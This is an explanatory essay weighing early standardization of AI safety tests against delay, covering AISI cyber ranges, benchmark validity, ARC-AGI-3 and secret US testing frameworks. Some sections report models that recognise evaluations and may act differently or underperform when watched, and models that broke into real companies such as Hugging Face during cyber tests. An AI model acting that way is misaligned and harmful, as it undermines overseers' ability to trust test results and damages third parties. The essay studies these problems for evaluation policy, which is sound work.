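# Premature standardization versus delay in setting AI safety test standards

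## What a test standard does and where AI safety testing stands

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers and some governments and outside organisations run evaluations on them, which are tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. These tests are new, and their designers revise them often. Developers, standards bodies and governments have to decide whether to write them into formal standards now or wait until researchers better understand what they measure. Setting a standard early could entrench a poor method and lead to unsafe systems being certified, while waiting leaves powerful systems in use with no common public test.

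The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses two kinds of test to assess whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The first is a suite of narrow tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks. The second is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must work through from a first foothold to full compromise. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

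### Process standards and test standards

The usual definition of a technical standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for common and repeated use, to bring the best achievable order to a given context. AISI uses its cyber test on successive models, but the test is not a standard by this definition because AISI can change it without anyone else's agreement.

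A process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI systems, sets out how an organisation must work but not what its product must score. For cyber risk, it might require a developer to assess each model's attacking ability before release, keep the results and name the person who decides. A developer could meet all of these requirements with a very weak test. A test standard specifies how to measure a property such as attacking ability, and sometimes what score counts as a pass. NIST notes that a rule about outcomes needs an agreed metric, and that process-oriented frameworks become especially important where none exists.

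### What a test standard would have to fix

A full standard for testing AI models on cyberattacks would specify the dataset (the tasks), the protocol (the conditions under which the model attempts them), the metric (the number testers compute from the results) and the pass mark (the value of the metric that decides whether the model passes).

The dataset raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI acknowledged that its narrow tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The two cyber ranges AISI was using at the time were longer, but they simulated small, undefended networks, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a defended network.

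AISI's protocol allows a model 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each narrow task. AISI says this limit understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that results remain comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate its metric. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks that more would probably raise performance further. A protocol also covers how testers verify success. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper proposing a set of cyber ranges, adds that a final success rate alone does not show which stages of an attack a model can manage.

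AISI measures performance on the narrow tasks by the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. AISI warns against treating the trend as a law, and two later models were well above it. Still, a limit set in minutes of human work would soon be out of date at either rate.

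AISI sets no pass mark. Suppose a regulator ruled that a model fails if it completes The Last Ones in three or more of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have passed on the two in ten that Digital Watch reported and failed on the three in ten that AISI gave soon afterwards. Chance alone can produce a difference of that size. A model with a true completion rate of one in four would complete the range two or fewer times in ten attempts, and so pass, about 53% of the time. Ten runs are enough to show that an attack is possible, but they are a weak basis for a legal limit that separates two completions from three.

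### From research method to legal requirement

Standards normally come late in the process. According to NIST, scientific work first produces guidelines and technical reports. A standards committee then draws on these to reach consensus, and supporting tools follow, such as datasets, reference software and procedures for checking compliance. A law may then refer to the standard, although organisations adopt most standards voluntarily. The cyber test has reached only the first stage, but we can work out how the later stages would affect it.

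While the test remains a research method, AISI can replace it at will. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it then built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result shows what they can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. A standard would have to specify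 which of the two to test, or require both. Even at this stage, AISI keeps a token limit that it knows is low, because a new one would break the comparison with older results.

If a body such as NIST recommended the test in a guideline, other laboratories would build software around it and publish their scores. A revision would make some of that software obsolete and the old scores hard to compare with new ones, though anyone could still ignore the guideline. Once a committee had turned the guideline into a standard, a revision would require a new consensus, and the companies whose models did well on the old version would take part in that decision.

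The next step is conformity assessment, which means checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. In certification, a third party attests to this in writing. By this point testing firms have trained staff and customers have relied on certificates, so any change to the test raises the question of whether models already certified would still pass. NIST, which sorts AI topics by their readiness for standardization, ranked both conformity assessment and test datasets as less ready than measurement methods, reasoning that both require prior agreement on what to test and how.

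In the last step, the test becomes part of how companies comply with the law. In the European Union, this often happens through a harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission requests to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards and has had to wait for them. To replace a cyber test at this stage, the standards body would have to revise the standard, the Commission would have to cite the new version, and companies would need time to switch.

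The danger that grows along this path is what economists and historians of technology call lock-in: people keep using a method after a better one is available, because switching is costly. Two other dangers come with it. False assurance occurs when passing a test raises confidence beyond what the test supports, and a certificate based on an undefended network of 20 machines could easily produce it. Crowding out occurs when the standardized method draws effort away from work on better ones. NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

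But people want some rigidity in a standard, because the steps that make a test hard to revise also make it hard to evade. A developer can drop a research method that gives an embarrassing result, or quietly change the token limit, but it can't do that as easily with a standard that its customers and regulators rely on.

### Who tests frontier AI in late 2026

Developers test their own models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Most such risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

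Government institutes are a second group. AISI tests some models before release and publishes results. It also works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

The third group consists of outside evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks much as AISI does for cyber tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with these evaluators in 2026, Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, amid questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Evaluators themselves told Huo and Inskeep (2026), in *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures*, that the science lags behind what people are calling for. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes political attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to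 effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries nonetheless want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

None of this has produced an agreed public pass mark. *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, Government Transformation's summary of the international report, found no consistent international baseline, even where individual jurisdictions were advancing their own testing. A developer and AISI can publish different cyber scores, and a hospital or ministry choosing a model has no common figure to compare either with. Giving evaluators more access will not supply that figure. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the harder question of how to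 make the results useful once evaluators have access.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report also found that reliable testing before release had become harder since the previous edition, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Waiting therefore leads to a better standard only if testing methods improve faster than models become harder to test, and in early 2026 it was not clear that they were doing so.

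*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restated the dilemma in almost the same terms: premature responses may entrench ineffective policies, and delay may leave society vulnerable. But there was now more evidence of the risks of delay. They wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, and that models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They regard SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as a way to ease the dilemma by generating more evidence.

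David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this idea as the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, when society could still control it, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* partly explains why control becomes harder: groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later control.

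Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched. The evidence dilemma adds that the remedy can become entrenched too, and a test standard can face both problems. While AISI's range is new, AISI can change it easily but knows little about how its results could be misleading. After ten years of certificates, its faults would be well known, but certificate holders would be defending it. Collingridge recommended keeping technology controllable by preferring decisions that people can later correct and by keeping several options open. Later writers on responsible innovation adopted his advice about correction, but Genus and Stirling think they have undervalued his advice about keeping options open.

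There are three competing positions on when to standardize AI safety tests. The first is to wait until researchers have shown that the measurements are sound. The second, anticipatory standardization, is to write a standard before the technology or its measurement has settled, partly to help it settle. The third is to issue a provisional standard with a stated expiry, review date or condition for revision. For example, a sunset clause ends the standard on a set date unless the authority renews it, and a revision trigger obliges the body in charge to revise the standard after a stated event or measurement.

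## The case for waiting until the measurements are sound

The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. A test standard is only as good as the measurement it prescribes.
2. Today's AI safety measurements are often not valid, because they miss the property they are supposed to measure, or not repeatable, because a small change in the set-up changes the result.
3. Turning a measurement into a standard hides these weaknesses from the people who rely on it, and makes them hard to correct.
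4. Standards bodies and governments should therefore hold off until the measurements are sound.

Hardly anyone disputes that a standard depends on its measurement, which is why NIST warned about standards that get ahead of the science. Most of the disagreement is about how bad the measurements are and what that implies. The case for waiting also assumes that the measurements will improve in the meantime.

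The UK government comes closest to accepting the whole argument for waiting, although it applied that argument to the firms that check AI systems and not to the systems themselves. Researchers who study evaluations have supplied most of the evidence that the measurements are weak, but several of them want some kinds of standards before the measurements are sound.

### The UK assurance roadmap

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and third-party firms do this for other companies. The department counted over 524 companies in the UK market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, but it could not tell how good their services were. Some AI assurance certifications existed, though none came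 from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

The government considered three ways to raise quality. Professionalisation would certify or register the individuals who do the work. Process certification would give a quality mark to a firm's procedure, such as its bias audit or performance testing. Under accreditation, UKAS would assess whether a firm is competent, impartial and consistent. The government left certification of AI products out of scope.

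The government chose to start with professionalisation and to move slowly. A consortium would spend its first year on groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. The government thought it might be premature to set up even a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately. It called process certification and accreditation promising, but judged that the market was not yet mature enough to realise their benefits.

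It gave several reasons for holding back on process certification. The relevant standards were new and few firms had adopted them. Certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also tailor their services to each client, mixing procedures in ways that a single certificate would not cover. Best practice was still emerging, so certifying a procedure "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Because certification is static, it would also make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improved.

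The government thought the market was too new and its services too varied for anyone to write general accreditation requirements for firms. There were also few standards that accredited firms could certify against. The government saw certifying management systems as the most feasible option in the near term, and UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard in the sense used earlier, so the government was readier to have someone check how an organisation works than to endorse a particular way of testing AI.

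The warning about consensus is the part that carries over best to test standards. Suppose a body certified a procedure for testing whether a chatbot helps people plan cyberattacks. Customers would reasonably take the certificate to mean that experts agree on how to test for this. If the experts are still arguing, the certificate misleads customers even when the firm has followed the procedure perfectly. (Whether a misleading certificate leaves people worse off than no certificate is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

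The other reasons support the argument less. Cost and the burden on small firms are commercial objections that would apply even to a perfectly valid test. The shortage of standards is hard to use as a reason for delaying them. The UK government called technical standards the "bedrock" of quality assurance, and it was waiting partly because others had not finished writing them.

### Calls for a science of evaluation

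The scientific version of the argument is older. In January 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *We Need A 'Science of Evals'*, which called for more rigorous testing methods. It starts by noting that companies had begun to tie safety decisions to evaluation results and that laws might soon do the same. A company that stood to lose a lot of money from a failed test might challenge the decision in court, and Apollo doubted that existing evaluations would withstand the challenge.

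Apollo's examples were mostly about prompts, the text that a tester gives the model. Sclar and colleagues had found in 2023 that subtle formatting changes could move some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had seen a shift of about five points after changes as small as relabelling the options in a multiple-choice question from (A) to (1). On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with one prompting technique and lost to it with another. Days later, Microsoft published another technique that narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's best result. These models are now long out of date, but any test of dangerous abilities faces the same problem. If a model fails to do something dangerous, the tester can't easily tell whether the model is incapable or the prompt was poor.

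Apollo described three stages through which a field of testing passes. In a nascent field, researchers explore and there are few agreed practices. In a maturing field, the people involved agree informally on norms, but nobody can yet base comprehensive laws on them. A mature field is "ready for law": it has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and everyone knows what follows from a given result. Apollo listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer:

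- What exactly does the evaluation measure, and do experts agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
- Do the results hold under different conditions?
- Do repeated runs give the same result?
- Does it support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is rarer than 1 in 10,000 in normal use?
- How well do results on current systems predict future ones?

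Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who included researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities, reached a similar conclusion in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They wrote that for many questions about real-world performance and safety "there are simply no valid, reliable evaluations available yet". By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context of its use.

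They also explained that early measurements tend to need replacing because researchers have to refine both the instrument and their idea of what they are measuring, and each changes the other. Early car safety efforts concentrated on drivers' mistakes. Later efforts focused on how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and European regulators then extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. A safety standard from the first period could have measured driver error perfectly and still missed most of what people later meant by a safe car. With generative AI, it is harder to define what to measure because developers deliberately leave its uses open and the same input can produce different outputs.

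### How well benchmarks measure what they claim to

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on validity. It reviews benchmarks for language models, which are published sets of tasks with a method of scoring. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, then filtered them by keyword, by automated screening and by hand to find 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about how each benchmark defined what it measured, how its creators chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed based on the scores.

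About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they tested for qualities such as "harmlessness", which people define differently. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their tasks from whatever data was easily available. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

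The 16% figure is probably the strongest evidence against setting a pass mark soon. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a regulator can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance, which was the problem with the hypothetical limit on AISI's cyber range.

The review's support for waiting has limits. It covers academic benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that it misses tests that companies develop and publish without peer review. Many of the tests that matter most for frontier AI safety are of that kind, and they may be better or worse. The judgements were also somewhat noisy. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also did not condemn every benchmark. They judged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring performance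 on school maths, but objected to treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests of how a model tends to behave rely on the model behaving the same way in ordinary use. That is doubtful if the model can tell when it is being tested. It might behave well because it is being tested, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

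In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked nine frontier models to tell evaluations from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of a model acting as an agent. The same year, researchers at Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluation in its written reasoning in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

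Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a more careful method. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model they tested scored highest, and all three companies have released stronger models since. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

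None of this shows how often models act on what they recognise. Li and colleagues measured an ability they had asked the models to use, and they note that nobody has yet checked whether models answer such questions honestly. They do cite some evidence of a link to behaviour. In several experiments, researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and the model's safety-relevant behaviour changed. Even the possibility of such a link is a problem for a test standard, because testers would be certifying the safe behaviour of a model that may have known it was being watched.

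Their study also illustrates the trouble with repeatability. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, understated other models' scores by up to 0.08, while the gap between the weakest and strongest of the 12 models was 0.13. The choice of real-use transcripts could also change the models' ranking. So a developer who wanted to show that its model was relatively unaware of tests could have helped its case by choosing the method.

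Making a test a standard might well make this worse. Bean and colleagues warn that test items are likely to leak into training data even when developers act in good faith, and that developers' techniques gradually become fitted to any benchmark they all try to improve on. A standard gives every developer a reason to work on the same test. Keeping some items secret would help with leaks, but less with a model that recognises a test's general style.

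### ARC-AGI-3: six months in the life of a test

ARC-AGI-3 is a capability test, not a safety test, but it shows how quickly models can saturate a carefully designed test. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the games, while frontier models scored below 1% as of March 2026. By 2 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. Certifying a single product under the Common Criteria would have taken about as long, or longer. By mid-November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

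GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from one of two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted one uses features that the model's developer built for it, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

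| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If this were a test of a dangerous ability, and the law banned releasing any model that scored above 50%, the standard set-up would have made the same model legal at three levels of effort and illegal at the other three. On the adapted set-up, it would have been illegal at all six.

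OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued over which set-up was right. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official environment, and OpenAI published a better result from its own. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September ARC Prize began to report both results because they measure different things. The standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A safety regulator would usually need the adapted result, because an attacker will use whatever tools are available. Unlike a standards committee, ARC Prize could add a second set-up at will.

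The designers also misjudged how AI systems would differ from people. Before the launch, they expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize built the series to measure the remaining gap between current AI and general intelligence, yet it does not regard a near-perfect score as proof that the gap has closed. It notes that the real world is far more open-ended than these games.

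Still, rapid saturation is less of a problem for some safety tests. If a regulator only wants to know whether a model can carry out a certain attack, the answer remains useful after every new model can do it, even though the test no longer ranks them. The dispute over set-ups is also partly an argument for a standard, since a standard settles which conditions apply.

### When would the waiting end?

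The main objection to this argument is that nobody who makes it has said how sound measurements must be before standards are set. The UK government judged that its market was "not yet mature enough" without saying what would make it mature enough. Apollo's six questions are a good guide to what to ask about a test, but Apollo did not say which answers would be acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues describe refinement as a process that continues for decades. If measurement is never finished, the argument can justify waiting indefinitely.

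Apollo's comparison with aviation illustrates the difficulty. It dated the maturity of aviation safety to after about 1960, but placed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 in the middle stage, when people were beginning to agree on basic standards. On this account, American lawmakers started to regulate flying more than thirty years before the field was "ready for law".

The researchers whose evidence supports waiting generally do not ask for it. Bean and colleagues describe a pressing need for shared standards, and do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. Weidinger and colleagues say that standards and shared infrastructure have made evaluation more thorough in other fields. Apollo Research cited its own call for a science of evaluation in comments to NIST, and recommended that the agency prioritize aligning domestic and international standards for evaluating powerful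 models. These researchers seem to think that some standards help measurement mature. A defender of waiting can accept this about standards for definitions or for reporting uncertainty, and still oppose a standard that sets the tasks and the pass mark.

Defenders of waiting can also repair the argument by naming the conditions that would end the wait. A committee might refuse to standardize a test until independent laboratories get the same result within a stated margin, reasonable changes to the set-up don't alter the verdict on a model, and scores predict how models behave in use. The wait would end separately for each test, so ARC-AGI-3 would have to wait, while a narrow test such as GSM8K might qualify for its limited purpose. But somebody still has to choose the margin. A stricter margin takes longer to meet, so the choice depends on how much harm is likely in the meantime, which the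 argument for waiting doesn't estimate.

Measurements may also not improve. In September 2026 Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading, and Apollo described his proposals as steps to take before models learn to hide deception. The finding that newer models are better at recognising tests also suggests that misalignment is getting harder to detect. If this continues, some tests of behaviour may be more informative now than in two years, and a condition for ending the wait would need a deadline in case the tests never meet it.

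## The case for setting standards now

People who want standards now argue that a standards body that waits is choosing to leave release decisions to private criteria. Companies are already releasing increasingly capable frontier models, and before each release somebody judges the model safe enough, whether or not the measurements are sound. Without a public standard, the criterion is set by the developer or by a government that may keep it secret, so outsiders can't compare judgements or point out mistakes. On this view, a common public test would let them do both even if it had faults, and their criticism would help to improve it.

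Events in 2026 strongly support the claims about capability and private criteria, but much less so the claim that an imperfect common test would have done better.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had done the same kind of thing three times. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites Reuters reports on both companies and an August report that a Meta system had also hacked another company during testing.

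Taylor describes the Hugging Face case as probably the most significant. During a test of its cyber abilities, a system using OpenAI's models exploited a security weakness to break into the systems that run Hugging Face's live services. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and shut it out. OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the source.

These incidents showed by accident that a model can break into a real company, which AISI's cyber ranges could not show because they are simulations. Since the break-ins happened during testing, they also weaken the idea that a developer can avoid the risk by holding a model back until the tests improve.

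### Developers' own criteria

Developers still mostly decide by their own criteria whether a model is safe enough to release. Even if one developer held a model back under its own rules, outsiders could not tell whether its competitors would hold back a model with the same test results, or whether a company with looser rules had already released a similar one.

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press story published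 by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The companies that signed also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all of its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

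With embedded evaluators, the public no longer has to take a company's word for everything. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose their methods and accept no payment that depends on their findings, so that these arrangements are credible. However, these rules for evaluators don't specify what a model has to achieve.

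One way to fill that gap is for evaluators to try to verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests. This would expose a company that overstates its safety, but it would do less about one that claims very little, unless someone outside the company decides which claims it has to make. A standard could specify those claims, and it would also help with the problem in the title of the Brookings article, that access is not evidence.

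### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework

A government that has no standard to rely on can hold back its rules, as the EU did with parts of its AI Act, or it can use criteria of its own. The United States did the latter. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days for two tasks:

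- Develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

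The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Three departments share the work on benchmarking, but the Director of the National Security Agency makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as both and objects that one official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts able to catch errors.

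The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day officials reviewed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). So the government has a test with a pass mark, but the public does not know its tasks, protocol, metric or pass mark. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

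Companies may also find it hard to decline a "voluntary" review, given how the government has already restricted models. In June, before the framework existed, it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that they were unavailable for nineteen days. Businesses that had built on Anthropic's models discovered that a government decision could cut off their supplier without warning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then went through a two-week restricted rollout. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access to such models and finds no published criteria for joining them. The Next Web described the result as a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

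The case for acting now holds even if the NSA chose an excellent threshold, because a developer can't predict whether its next model will be covered, and a researcher who thinks the benchmark misses an important kind of attack can't examine it. Contributors to Tech Policy Press contrasted this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria and courts or independent experts can later review the records.

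### The reasons for secrecy

The government has said little publicly about why it keeps the framework secret, and the White House declined to comment to Axios. Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid input from outside experts. In June, officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials.

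Security would be a plausible reason for both decisions, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help an attacker choose a model. Several critics accept that some secrecy is necessary. De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle and would keep some technical detail classified. In a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd endorsed the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited its research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

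These concerns don't explain why everything has to be secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption bit length while classifying its assessment methods. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limit for reviews, and the number of models it has reviewed. That would let companies know what to expect while giving attackers very little information.

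Liu proposes a more modest remedy, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the evaluation standards while cleared agencies kept the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. However, they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check. The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it would not give the public a test. Liu does ask NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

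Little of this had changed by November. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

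CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader, still was not publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and money. In July, NIST also launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform does not determine which models the order covers.

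### A public tier of tests

The most developed proposal for public tests comes from Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023. He regards the classified benchmark as a good first step and wants CAISI to add a public tier of evaluations. That tier would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material, because expert groups from NIST's consortium already work on these. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show which constraints they had checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. NIST has validated cryptographic products in a similar way since 1995, and Taylor credits that scheme with creating a market for trustworthy ones.

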